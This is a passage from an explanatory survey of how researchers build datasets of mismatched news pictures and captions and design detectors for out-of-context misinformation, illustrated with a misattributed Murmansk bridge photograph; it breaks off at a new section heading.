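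Other researchers use numbers instead of categories. *Is this an example image?* (2019) describes two scales that Henning and Ewerth proposed. *Cross-modal mutual information* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many entities or concepts the picture and text share. *Semantic correlation* runs from −1 (contradiction) through 0 (no connection) to 1 (full agreement). *Understanding, Categorizing and Predicting Semantic Image-Text Relations* (2019) adds a third variable, which records whether the picture or the text is dominant, and derives eight classes. In its "Contrasting" class, the picture and text share content but have a correlation of −1.

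These scales suit visible contradictions better than context mismatches. Anyone who didn't know the history of the Murmansk photograph would give it the same scores with either caption. A designer who wants realistic context mismatches therefore has to keep the caption close to what the picture shows and change the event the picture comes from, which isn't visible.

### Random swaps

The simplest way to make a false pair is to give a picture a random caption from the same collection. Jaiswal and colleagues did this with Flickr pictures in 2017 to build the MAIM dataset. Sabir and colleagues objected in *Deep Multimodal Image-Repurposing Detection* (2018) that such pairs are unlikely to fool anyone, because a picture of an elephant can end up with a caption about a dining table.

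Luo and colleagues measured how easy random swaps are to spot. On a random sample of 40,000 captioned news pictures, they had CLIP, which had not been trained specifically on news, choose between the right picture for a caption and four random ones. It picked the right picture 97.39% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The test, which was to pick the picture that belongs with a caption out of five, was easy because five random news pictures rarely share a subject. If the caption is about a collapsed railway bridge in Murmansk, the four wrong pictures might show a footballer, a minister, a hospital and a beach. CLIP can pick the right picture by matching the bridge, without any information about Murmansk.

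A detector trained on images with random captions accepts far too many misleading pairs as true. In *Synthetic Misinformers*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of detector on 18 differently made sets of false pairs and tested each version on COSMOS. The version trained on random captions recognised 92.4% of the true pairs but only 12.0% of the misleading ones. In all its false training pairs, the image and caption were about unrelated subjects, so it apparently accepted almost any pair whose subjects matched.

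### Replacing names and places

To keep false captions on topic, Sabir and colleagues changed only the names in them. Their dataset, MEIR, uses Flickr pictures with captions and GPS coordinates. They grouped pictures that were taken within about 1.3 kilometres of each other and had similar content and text. They then swapped names of people, organisations or places between unrelated groups, to avoid swapping names between two pictures of the same thing. When they changed a place, they also changed every other mention of it and the coordinates.

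Sabir and colleagues altered 28,976 of the 57,940 items in the main set, giving 14,397 a false place, 7,337 a false person and 7,242 a false organisation. A detector can look up related pictures in a separate reference set of 82,156 unaltered items.

The MEIR paper considers people unlikely to see through its changes, but its own examples are not very convincing. One caption places a convent completed in 1555 at the Dorena Bridge, in Oregon. Another credits the author Neil Gaiman with a space pod made of Lego, and a third has a coin-grading company holding a "Sunday competition". *AIRD* (2019) also criticises MEIR's swaps as not deceptive enough, because the new names come from unrelated captions.

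*Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework* (2021) lists wrong names among three typical relations between image and text in real-world fake posts, and shows examples in which the text names one person and the picture shows another. Swapping names is also practical for building tests because the label "mismatched" is almost certain to be correct, as when a caption places a Mexican convent in Oregon.

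An altered caption can look odd on its own, as TamperedNews showed. *Synthetic Misinformers* tries to reduce this problem by taking the new names from a similar item. CLIP finds the closest picture or caption on the same topic, and the program swaps names of the same type. The program is then more likely to replace a finance minister's name with another politician's than with a novelist's.

### Retrieving a similar picture

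Luo and colleagues made all the false pairs in their dataset, *NewsCLIPpings*, by putting unaltered captions out of context, each with a genuine picture from another story. The captions and pictures come from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. They kept only captions of 5 to 30 words with at least two names, which left 509,730 true pairs.

A program starts with a true pair, (img₁, cap₁), and searches for a second true pair, (img₂, cap₂). It then combines the second picture with the first caption to make the false pair (img₂, cap₁). The false pair leaves out cap₂, but the program can use that caption to find img₂. There are four search strategies.

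| Strategy | What the program compares | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Caption to picture | cap₁ with img₂, using CLIP | The most similar picture |
| Caption to caption | cap₁ with cap₂, using CLIP | The picture belonging to the most similar caption |
| Person | cap₁ with cap₂, using a sentence-comparison model | A picture of the same person, from the least similar caption |
| Scene | img₁ with img₂, using a network trained to recognise places | The picture with the most similar setting |

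The person strategy uses the least similar caption in order to show the right person on the wrong occasion. Both captions must name the person, a detector must find somebody in the picture, and the two settings must not be too alike. Luo and colleagues also trained a text model to remove generic captions that would fit any picture of that person. For the scene strategy, they excluded captions that name people, since portraits reveal little about the setting.

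The strategies can select very different pictures for the same caption. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami, comparing the caption with pictures gave a photo of a flood in New York. Comparing captions gave a photo of the president of a Japanese company, and comparing scenes gave one of a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed.

To reduce the risk that the new pair is accidentally true, the two original pairs must be at least 30 days apart, and their captions must not share any names. The person strategy is exempt from the rule about names because it depends on a shared name.

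#### Filtering out the easy pairs

Even after these searches, the true picture often matched the caption better than the substitute did, and CLIP could have used the difference to detect the mismatched pairs. Luo and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs by CLIP's similarity scores. Let s₁ be CLIP's score for cap₁ and its true picture, and s₂ its score for cap₁ and a substitute.

1. For each caption, the program ranks the possible substitutes according to the search strategy.
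2. It takes the highest-ranked substitute for which s₂ is at least as large as s₁. If there is none, it takes the highest-ranked of the others.
3. It discards the cases with the largest gap, s₁ − s₂, until the substitute scores at least as high as the true picture in half of the remaining cases.

Suppose CLIP compares the true picture with a substitute for each of ten captions. The substitute scores at least as high for four of them, and the true picture leads by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12 for the other six. CLIP therefore ranks the true picture first for six captions out of ten. Discarding the two cases with the largest leads, 0.09 and 0.12, reduces this to four out of eight, which is no better than chance.

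The dataset has about 988,000 different pairs. A smaller mixed split of 85,360 pairs draws equally on the four strategies. Every caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, so the text is balanced in the same way as VERITE's true captions. The pictures are fully balanced only in the person split.

### How models and people did on NewsCLIPpings

An image-only model scored 52.9% on the mixed split, so the images alone provide very little help in spotting false pairs. CLIP scored 60.2% after further training on such pairs, recognising 70.1% of the true pairs but only 50.4% of the false ones. Its overall score was above the 50% from the filtering because the filter used CLIP's original similarity score, whereas the trained version could learn other differences. Training on pairs from all four strategies together raised the score to 66.1%.

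The filtering makes the test hard for one particular version of CLIP, and later detectors did much better. Papadopoulos and colleagues report in *Synthetic Misinformers* that a different classifier reached 65.7% on the mixed split with the same version of CLIP and 77.1% with a larger version.

Luo and colleagues also tested people on 200 pairs, 50 from each strategy, half of them true. For each pair, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether the image could belong to the caption. They were told not to use a search engine. On average they were right 65.6% of the time. The CLIP model trained on all four strategies scored 66.5% on the same pairs.

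The workers were right about 96.2% of the true pairs but only 35.0% of the false ones. The wording of the question may be part of the reason. A picture of Hillary Clinton speaking at a university in 2014 *could* belong to a caption about a speech in Las Vegas in 2016, so "yes" is a reasonable answer even though the pair counts as false. Asking whether the picture *did* come from that event might have made the workers more suspicious, but they would probably have rejected more true pairs too.

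The workers seem to have had some sense of their limits. They judged pairs correctly 58.9% of the time when they said a search engine would help, compared with 76.0% otherwise. They found the scene pairs easiest and the person pairs hardest. Recognising the person doesn't help with a person pair, because the image does show the person named in the caption.

### The same method on Twitter

*Twitter-COMMs* (Biamby, Luo and colleagues, 2021) applied retrieval to 884,331 English-language tweets about climate change, COVID-19 or military vehicles, all with pictures. The researchers made some false pairs by choosing a random picture, usually from the same topic. For the others, they took the picture from the tweet with the most similar text, as in the caption-to-caption strategy. This let them compare random and retrieved pairs directly.

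A CLIP-based detector was 92% to 94% accurate on random pairs in all three topics, but on retrieved pairs its accuracy was 79.8% for climate change, 78.1% for COVID-19 and 74.7% for military vehicles. Biamby and colleagues suggest that military vehicles were hardest partly because they look alike.

They also divided each topic into narrower subjects, such as drones or floods. When the substitute picture of a military vehicle came from a different subject, the detector caught 78.3% of the false pairs while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. When it came from the same subject, the detector caught 60.0%.

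The detector's performance varied with the relation between picture and text, even in ordinary tweets. Biamby and colleagues sorted the tweets with a model trained on the categories that Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro developed for Twitter in *Categorizing and Inferring the Relationship between the Text and Image*. At the same 10% rate of false alarms, the detector caught 85.2% of false pairs where the picture represented something in the text, and 77.0% where it didn't. The sorting was rough, since the model was right about this only 62% of the time.

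The detector had mixed results on false pairs made by people. In a set based on news pictures, people had deliberately introduced inconsistencies into true pairs, and the detector caught only 42.2% of these at the same rate of false alarms. It caught 87.7% in a similar set based on tweets, but that set had only 122 false pairs. Evidently, a detector that does well on automatically made mismatches won't necessarily do well on those people make.

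### Adding captions that people wrote to mislead

Out-of-context pairs lack the irony, exaggeration and emotion of many real-world fakes, because their captions are ordinary news captions. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to add these qualities with *CHASMA*, a method that pairs genuine news pictures with misleading captions from Fakeddit, the collection of Reddit posts.

For a true pair with image I and caption C, the program draws a random number p between 0 and 1. It then chooses the false caption F, from about 400,000 candidates, that gives the highest value of

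sim(C, F) if p ≤ 0.5

sim(I, F) if p > 0.5

Here sim is cosine similarity, computed with CLIP. In effect, the program chooses at random, with equal probability, whether the false caption should resemble the true caption or the picture. For example, it took a joke caption about a demonstration from an illustration and paired it with a photograph of a real protest.

The result is 1.2 million miscaptioned images and the same number of true pairs. The program used only 145,891 of the candidate captions, so each appears with about eight images on average. A smaller version, *CHASMA-D*, uses each false caption once.

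Papadopoulos and colleagues checked 100 of the false pairs by hand.

| Result of the check | Share |
|---|---|
| Misleading through the combination of picture and caption | 73% |
| Asymmetric, with one half misleading by itself | 12% |
| Accidentally true | 6% |
| Unclear | 9% |

One accidentally true pair showed firefighters near a fire with the caption "Firemen battling a blaze". An unclear pair combined a loosely related picture with a clickbait headline about falling house prices. Even so, 73% is far more than the roughly 14% found in Fakeddit itself.

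### How much the picture matters

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained detectors separately for each method of making false pairs, then tested them on new pairs made the same way. Comparing the scores with and without the picture shows what each method actually tests.

| How the false pairs were made | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing within a topic | 50.0% | 50.0% | 96.6% |
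| Retrieval by similar caption (NewsCLIPpings) | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% |
| Random name swaps within a topic | 82.6% | 52.1% | 91.2% |
| Name swaps from a similar item | 65.5% | 54.0% | 70.3% |
| MEIR | 72.2% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| CHASMA | 90.1% | 50.0% | 91.3% |

A detector needs both the image and the caption to catch pairs made by random pairing or retrieval, but it relies mostly on the caption when the pairs are made by swapping names. Taking the names from a similar item makes the captions less suspicious. It also makes the whole task harder, and adding the image then improves the detector's score by only about five points.

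CHASMA's text-only score of 90.1% is the most striking. Its true captions come from news organisations and its false ones from Reddit, and the two styles are probably easy to tell apart. Testing a model on CHASMA would therefore reveal little about whether it can compare a picture with its caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues intended CHASMA for training and VERITE for testing.

Adding CHASMA-D to the training data raised the best network's accuracy on VERITE from 47.7% to 52.1%. Surprisingly, the score for miscaptioned images, the type that CHASMA imitates, fell by about two points, while the scores for out-of-context and true pairs rose by nine and six points.

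More subtle training pairs also improved accuracy on COSMOS, though not by much. Training on random captions gave 52.2% accuracy, name swaps from similar items gave 56.9%, and a combination of such swaps and retrieved pairs gave 58.1%. That was the best result in *Synthetic Misinformers* for a detector that used both picture and caption, but a text-only detector reached 59.1%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, and COSMOS has its own flaws, so these results are weak evidence that any of the methods closely imitates real fakes.

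### When a "false" pair is true

When a program builds mismatched pairs, it labels them false because the picture and caption came from different sources, without checking whether the caption happens to be true of the picture. These labels are rarely wrong when pictures are swapped at random, but errors become more likely the more closely the substitute resembles the right picture.

Suppose the caption "Firemen battling a blaze" is true of one in every thousand pictures in a news archive. A randomly chosen picture would rarely fit it, but a search for the most similar picture would almost always find one that does, so nearly every "false" pair made from this caption would be true. A caption that named the building and the date would cause this error much less often, because it is true of only a few pictures.

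The rules in NewsCLIPpings guard against this by making it less likely that both pictures come from the same event, but they also exclude some of the most realistic mismatches. If one caption mentions Murmansk, Russia, and the other Kursk, Russia, the shared name "Russia" rules out the pair. The dataset would therefore tend to omit cases like the mix-up of the two bridges that spread on Facebook, while the bridge in Chile would pass.

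Filtering by CLIP score doesn't solve the problem either. It discards pairs whose substitute image fits the caption much worse than the original, but an accidentally true pair probably fits well and stays in.

Whether some pairs are misleading is debatable, even when the picture clearly comes from elsewhere. One NewsCLIPpings caption says people in Moscow will have to find other winter getaways, such as Thailand or Vietnam. The substitute picture shows a man with luggage crossing the Brooklyn Bridge in the snow. An editor might use that picture to illustrate winter travel, and many readers wouldn't feel deceived.

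A correctly labelled pair can also be impossible to judge from the post alone. In Luo and colleagues' study, all five workers accepted 31 of the 100 false pairs as genuine. The researchers estimated that someone who recognised the people or knew more about the context could identify about two thirds of these as false. In the other ten or so, the picture is from another story but nothing in the post seems to show it. It is fair to count these as a model's errors only if the model can search for evidence.

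Wrong labels limit the score that a perfect detector can achieve. If half of a test's pairs are labeled false, and 6% of those are actually true, as in the CHASMA sample, a detector that judged every pair correctly would score 97%. If it also agreed with the labels on only half of the 9% that are unclear, it would score about 95%. A model that scored higher would probably have learned how the designers made the pairs. These figures are rough, since finding 6 true pairs in a sample of 100 is compatible with an actual rate of about 3% to 12%.

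Pairs labeled as true can be mislabeled too. In Twitter-COMMs, "pristine" means only that someone posted the picture and text together, so a tweet about COVID-19 that was misleading from the start would count as true.

### Generated text and pictures, checked by people

Human review is the obvious remedy for wrong labels. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, September 2026) presents *Weibo26*, a Chinese dataset that combines AI-generated material with human review. Of its 15,154 pairs, 9,473 count as real news and 5,681 as fake. The designers started with news they could confirm and rumours that fact-checkers or authorities had debunked, then used AI models to replace either the text or the picture in some of the pairs.

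| Text | Picture | Real news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Confirmed news | Debunked news |
| Generated | Original, from real news | Text keeps the facts | Text changes a fact, such as a name, place or time |
| Original | Generated | Picture fits the true text | Picture fits the false text |

No pair has both generated text and a generated picture. Both kinds of generated material appear in real and fake news, so a detector can't identify fake news just by checking whether something was generated.

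Three reviewers examined every pair, and it entered the dataset only if they all agreed. They checked whether generated material kept or changed the facts as intended. If a pair failed, the designers dropped it or generated a new version for another review. Unlike the workers in Luo and colleagues' study, the reviewers could use public evidence about each story. Requiring unanimity should greatly reduce wrong labels, but it also excludes ambiguous pairs, which are likely to include the most subtle mismatches.

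Weibo26 is still mainly a test of the text. Shen and colleagues' detector scored 91.0% with text and pictures, 88.8% without the pictures, and 64.1% without the text, which is barely more than the 62.5% of pairs in the dataset that are real. This is partly because, when false text comes with a generated picture, the picture matches the text, so comparing them reveals no conflict. Only the other kind of generated fake, false text about a genuine news picture, produces a miscaptioned image.

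The labels also depend on a narrow definition of "real", which requires only that the content agree with the facts. A true report about students who work as climbing companions on Mount Tai counts as real news even if its picture is generated, as long as the picture fits the story. A reader could still mistake that picture for a photograph of those students.

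## Judging the match from the post alone

Weibo26's reviewers could look up each story, but a platform that screens millions of posts may want a verdict before anyone searches for evidence. Many detectors therefore use only the picture and the caption. Some compute a single similarity score, while others generate a second picture for comparison.

### A threshold on similarity

The simplest detector computes image-text similarity and flags every pair that scores below a fixed threshold. Invented scores for five posts about a collapsed bridge show where this method fails.

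| Picture | Caption | Honest? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | No | 0.10 |
| Minister at a desk | The minister ordered an inquiry into the Murmansk collapse | Yes | 0.20 |
| Bridge in Chile | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | No | 0.29 |
| Bridge near Murmansk | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | Yes | 0.30 |
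| Bridge near Murmansk | The bridge collapsed in 2022, during the war | No | 0.31 |

A threshold of 0.15 catches only the footballer post. Raising it to 0.295 also catches the Chilean bridge post, but flags the honest post about the minister. Catching the false caption about the war requires a threshold above 0.31, at which the detector flags all five posts. No threshold classifies more than three of the five posts correctly, and flagging every post also gets three right.

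A similarity threshold works when the wrong picture has nothing to do with the text. In *How does fake news use a thumbnail?*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2022) paired news headlines with preview pictures from random other articles. A threshold midway between the average scores of matching and mismatched pairs classified 93.4% of the test pairs correctly. A small neural network trained on the same CLIP features reached 92.7%. The test favoured the threshold, though, because the researchers left out pictures with faces and the quarter of matching pairs with the lowest similarity.

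CLIP does much worse when the picture broadly suits the caption. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, took 4,406 captioned news photographs and used an image generator to change one detail in each, such as a flag, a uniform or a street sign, so that the detail no longer suited the place or period. CLIP scored about 40 out of 100 on macro-F1, where always giving the same answer scores 33 and random guessing scores about 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored about 54.

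The model Zeng and colleagues trained scored 95, or 90 when the inserted details were new to it. But all the inconsistent pictures were AI-edited and none of the consistent ones were, so the model may have learned to detect the editing as well as inserted details such as a wrong flag. It also beat the other models on pictures from an unfamiliar generator, so it wasn't relying on one generator's traces, but it could still have relied on signs of editing in general.

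### Comparing two captions for the same picture

Many claims in the *COSMOS* test set are false regardless of the picture. *COSMOS* also introduced a detection method, which takes a picture that has appeared with two captions and checks whether the captions describe the same object but differ in meaning.

The method first learns which objects a caption describes:

1. An object detector draws boxes around up to ten objects in a picture, and a network turns each box into a list of 300 numbers.
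2. A program replaces the names in the caption with general terms, so that "Granby" becomes "location". Another network turns the result into 300 numbers.
3. The program multiplies the caption's list by each box's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The highest total is the score for the picture and caption.
4. It does the same with a random caption from another picture, then adjusts the networks so that the true caption scores higher by a set margin.

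The penalty during training is

loss = max(0, S_random − S_true + margin)

Suppose the margin is 1, the true caption scores 3 and the random one scores 2.5. The penalty is 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 0.5, and it falls to 0 once the true caption scores 1 higher than the random one. Nobody has to label misleading posts, because 160,000 ordinary captioned pictures provide both the true and the random captions.

To test a picture with two captions, the program finds the best-matching box for each caption. It then calculates the boxes' overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A separate language model, S-BERT, rates how similar the captions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If the overlap is above 0.5 and the similarity is below 0.5, the program classifies the picture as out of context.

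The boxes help because two captions can differ and both be true if they describe different parts of the same image, such as a firefighter and the burning house. On the *COSMOS* test set, the method was 85% accurate, compared with 77% for S-BERT, which used only the captions. The gain depended on the text encoder. With two older encoders, the full method scored 76% and 78%, about the same as S-BERT.

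The rule can flag true captions and miss false ones. "This bridge carried trains to the port" and "Floodwater brought this bridge down" could both be true of one photograph, but the program might flag them because they describe the same object and differ in meaning. The program replaces names in the test captions too, so "A bridge collapsed near Murmansk" and "A bridge collapsed near Kursk" would become the same sentence, and the program would pass the picture.

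The method's main limitation is that someone must already have found a second caption, and most posts come with only one. Even with two captions, the method doesn't identify which is false, and both may be false.

*MultiCaption* (Martins Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) presents a larger collection for the same task, with 11,088 pairs of claims in 64 languages. Two claims about the same image or video count as contradictory if they can't both be true. In one case, the Italian Navy released a photograph of a migrant boat sinking off Libya in May 2016, and people reused it as a picture of a disaster near Greece in 2023.

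Many of the contradictory pairs combine a false claim with the title of a fact-check that gives the picture's real origin. Martins Frade and colleagues removed titles that merely denied the claim, such as "This image is not from France", because a program could detect the denial without understanding the rest. They found expressions from their list of such denials in 56% of the out-of-context examples in *COSMOS*.

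The tested models were given only the two claims, not the picture. Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, was 64.4% accurate on the new collection before training on this task and 91.0% afterwards. On *COSMOS*, the same training raised its accuracy only from 82.3% to 83.4%, still close to the 85% reached by the method that uses the picture.

Part of the large gain on the new collection may come from style. The contradictory pairs include a fact-checker's title, while the other pairs consist of two claims, so a model could learn to recognise titles. But the results also suggest that the picture helps mainly by linking the two captions. Given two captions for the same picture, a program can often find the contradiction in the text. It still needs the picture's true origin to determine which caption is false.

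### Mixing image and text features

A *fusion classifier* needs only one caption. Shalabi, Felouat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Chat-Based Large Vision Language Models for Multimodal Out-Of-Context Detection*, give the general formula, here in words:

verdict = classify(mix(image features, text features))

The features are lists of numbers like CLIP's, and the classifier learns from labelled pairs which combinations are misleading. The mixing step can join the lists end to end, or add, subtract or multiply them entry by entry. Multiplying (4, 3) by (3, 4), the invented lists for the Murmansk photograph and its true caption, gives (12, 12), which adds up to 24, the top of the cosine fraction. A fusion classifier can therefore compute the similarity, and it can also weight some entries more than others.

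Such classifiers often score well on general fake-news collections. *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (2022) reports average accuracy above 90% on Weibo, a collection of Chinese social media posts, and above 94% on Politifact, a collection of fact-checked American news. But a story can be fake for reasons unrelated to its picture, so these scores don't measure how well the classifier compares the picture with the text.

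Shalabi and colleagues used a vision-language model, MiniGPT-4, instead of a purpose-built mixing network. They trained only the layer that passes image features to the language model, and had it answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the picture and caption belonged together. Accuracy on the mixed split of NewsCLIPpings, the collection of retrieved mismatches, rose from 63% to 80%. It was 84% on pairs with similar scenes but only 71% on pairs that show the right person on the wrong occasion. The trained model gives no reasons, so a user can't tell whether it recognised a wrong building or just found the combination unusual.

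### Checking the caption phrase by phrase

A single verdict on a post doesn't show which part of the caption is wrong. In *Interpretable Multimodal Out-of-Context Detection with Soft Logic Regularization*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split each caption into phrases, such as names, verbs and descriptions, and estimate whether the picture supports each one. They count an image-caption pair as true only if every phrase is consistent with the picture.

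Strict logic allows only true or false, which makes it hard to train a network gradually. *Soft logic* uses probabilities instead. If pᵢ is the probability that phrase i is consistent with the picture, then

P(pair is true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(pair is false) = 1 − P(pair is true)

Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.95 to "a railway bridge", 0.90 to "collapsed" and 0.50 to "near Murmansk". The product is about 0.43, so the pair is more likely false than true, and "near Murmansk" is the phrase most likely to be wrong. During training, the network learns to make its overall prediction agree with this product. Training needs labels only for whole pairs, which is practical because nobody has labelled the phrases.

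Used alone, the product would penalise long captions. Ten phrases with a probability of 0.93 each have a product of only 0.48, so the rule would reject the caption even though no single phrase looks doubtful. The method's full network also uses features of the whole picture and caption, which may reduce this problem.

With CLIP as its base, the method raised accuracy on the mixed split of NewsCLIPpings from 67.3% to 70.5%. Ma and colleagues show several examples in which it highlights a plausibly mismatched phrase, but they don't measure how often it picks the right one. It can flag "a wedding" under a picture of a funeral, but a low probability for "near Murmansk" may just mean that the picture doesn't show the place.

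### Generating something to compare

Comparing two pictures or two texts is easier than comparing a picture with a text. Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation*, therefore generate a counterpart for each half of the post. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes a picture from the caption, and a captioning model, BLIP-2, writes a caption for the original picture. The detector then computes the similarity between the original picture and caption, between the two captions, and between the two pictures. A small network uses these scores to classify the post.

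The method was 68% accurate on the mixed split of NewsCLIPpings and 67% accurate without the generated picture, so the picture added very little. The captioning model would probably describe both the Murmansk and the Chilean photographs as a collapsed bridge over a river. The image generator might produce much the same wreck for 2020 as for 2022. Shalabi and colleagues acknowledge that the two halves of a pair often share people and places but differ in date.

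A newer method predicts the features of the true caption without writing it out. In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) first used a vision-language model to falsify genuine news captions, in one case changing a protest against austerity to a demonstration in favour of it. They then trained a network to use the picture and the false caption to predict the list of numbers that CLIP produces for the original caption. A classifier receives this prediction along with the post's features.

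The method improved on earlier detectors by 4.3% at telling true pairs from miscaptioned images, and by 3.0% at telling true pairs from out-of-context ones. Banners in the picture or typical patterns in news captions might help the network predict that a protest opposed austerity, but it could predict only a likely date for the Murmansk bridge.

### A single score rivals complex detectors

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, tested how much of this complexity is necessary. They gave a small neural network only one number, the similarity between picture and caption as measured by a larger version of CLIP. The network classified 80.7% of the NewsCLIPpings mixed split correctly, almost as many as RED-DOT, a much more complex network from the same group.

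| Detector, without outside evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarities with a generated picture and caption | 68.0% |
| Soft logic with CLIP | 70.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 after training | 80.0% |
| One similarity score | 80.7% |
| RED-DOT | 81.7% |

The table isn't a fair ranking of methods, because the detectors use different encoders. The detector in the first row, for example, uses a smaller version of CLIP. But a good encoder and a single number were evidently enough to match or beat most of the more elaborate designs.

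Papadopoulos and colleagues then added evidence from web searches. For each post, they kept the most similar picture from a search for the caption and the most similar text from a search for the picture. The network received six similarity scores, one for each pair among these two items and the post's own picture and caption. Its accuracy rose to 90.0%, compared with 90.3% for RED-DOT with evidence and 88.4% for SNIFFER, a detector built on a large language model. Adding the six scores to a larger network raised accuracy to 93.3%.

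These results reveal a weakness in the benchmark. Its true pairs come from four major news outlets, so a search often returns the original article or a closely related one. The typical similarity between the post's picture and the retrieved one was 0.91 for true pairs and 0.69 for out-of-context pairs. A classifier can learn to label a pair true when the search returns near-copies of the picture, without checking any facts. This pattern is so simple that another classifier did well after training on only 710 pairs, about 1% of the training data.

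The researchers also applied the six-score network to VERITE, the test built from real fact-checks, where the scores are much less helpful.

| VERITE | True pairs | Out-of-context pairs | Miscaptioned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median similarity, picture and caption | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Median similarity, picture and retrieved picture | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Median similarity, caption and retrieved text | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
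| Share classified correctly | 89.9% | 70.8% | 12.4% |

The network missed nearly nine out of ten miscaptioned images. On a test with equal numbers of true pairs and miscaptioned images, it was 51.2% accurate, barely better than chance. False captions resembled the retrieved text more closely than true captions did, perhaps because reposts and fact-checks repeat them. A detector that treats similarity as a sign of truth would rate the false caption as more likely to be true.

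Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that a high score on NewsCLIPpings doesn't show that a detector can judge facts. They recommend that researchers also test on misleading posts that people have checked by hand, and include miscaptioned images as well as out-of-context pairs.

### Are deceptive posts less well matched?

Many of these detectors rely on the assumption that the picture and caption match less well in deceptive posts than in honest ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, build it into training. Their dataset, OmniFake, contains 98,592 real, human-made and AI-manipulated posts. They argue that people who make fakes often take pictures from unrelated sources, which weakens the match. Their detector's training therefore includes the penalty

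L = Σ_real (s − 1)² + Σ_deceptive (s + 1)²

where s is the cosine similarity between the detector's image and text features, and "deceptive" means human-made fakes. If s is 0.3, a real post adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to the penalty, and a deceptive one adds (0.3 + 1)² = 1.69. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for real posts and −1 for deceptive ones.

Adding the penalty raised accuracy across OmniFake's five categories from 79.7% to 82.5%, and the F1 score from 78.0 to 82.2. *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features* (2026) makes a similar assumption, treating only posts that aren't rumours as examples of matching image and text.

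But the gain doesn't prove the assumption. In the OmniFake detector, an encoder mixes information from the picture and the caption before the program computes s. The network can therefore lower s for any post it recognises as fake, even if it does so from the caption's style. Style may well help, because all the human-made fakes come from Reddit, while some of the real posts come from news organisations. The detector was only 52% accurate on 100 newly collected news posts. Two rival detectors scored 48% and 47%, but these differences are too small to mean much in a sample of that size.

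Choi and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they measured similarity with a version of CLIP that had not been trained on fake news. They compared 106,409 articles from five general news outlets with 3,306 from four outlets that earlier researchers had classed as unreliable. Preview pictures matched headlines less well at the unreliable outlets, where average similarity was about 0.6 standard deviations lower, a difference statisticians consider medium-sized.

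A difference of that size is little help in judging a single post. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 62% of each group correctly. In this sample, it would flag about 2,000 articles from the unreliable outlets and about 41,000 from the others, so only about one in 21 flagged articles would come from an unreliable outlet. The labels also apply to outlets, not articles, and an unreliable outlet may publish a true story with a poorly chosen stock photograph.

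The relation between similarity and truth isn't always steady either. *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* found that news with high similarity was more likely to be real. But on Gossipcop, a collection of celebrity news, it found that the share of real stories fell and then rose sharply as similarity increased.

Honest news photographs often don't show what their captions name. About 90% of the captions in *COSMOS* name a country, city or other political unit, 74% name a person and 48% an organisation. A photograph of a minister at a desk rarely shows which country the minister governs. Even when the named person is in the picture, CLIP may not match the name to the face. Choi and colleagues found that it does this poorly, especially for people who aren't famous. One low-scoring example was an ordinary *New York Post* story about the mayor of Tampa.

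The assumption also fails for many deceptive posts, because someone passing off an old photograph as new has good reason to choose one that suits the caption. In VERITE, the median score for out-of-context pairs is 0.07 below that for true pairs, but the median for miscaptioned images is only 0.02 below. A detector that treats a poor match as a sign of deception will therefore tend to pass the Murmansk photograph with its false caption and flag the honest post with the minister's portrait.

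## Finding out where the picture came from

Nothing in the post shows that the Murmansk photograph dates from 2020, so fact-checkers look for earlier copies of it. Researchers have spent several years automating that search.

### The bridge photograph, step by step

A *reverse image search* uses a picture as the query in place of words. The search engine turns the picture into a compact code that stays nearly the same when someone crops, shrinks or recompresses it, then returns pages that carry pictures with similar codes. For the Facebook post that placed the Murmansk bridge in the Kursk region, the full procedure would go like this:

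1. Search with the photograph. This should return pages that published it in 2020.
2. Read those pages for captions, headlines and publication dates.
3. Search with the caption. This returns reports about a bridge that partly collapsed in the Kursk region in 2022.
4. Extract the date, place and event from both sets of pages.
5. Compare them with the post.
6. Give a verdict, with links to the pages that support it.

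| | The post | Pages that carry the photograph | Pages that match the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2022 | June 2020 | 1 May 2022 |
| Place | Kursk region | Near Murmansk | Kursk region |
| Event | A railway bridge collapsed | A railway bridge collapsed after snowmelt and high water | A railway bridge partly collapsed, amid reports of sabotage |

A photograph published in June 2020 can't show something that happened in May 2022, so finding an earlier copy can refute a caption. But a search that finds no copy from before May 2022 doesn't confirm the caption, because an earlier page may have disappeared or the search engine may never have indexed it.

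A search on the caption alone would have missed the error, since it would only have confirmed the Kursk collapse.

### Searching from both halves of the post

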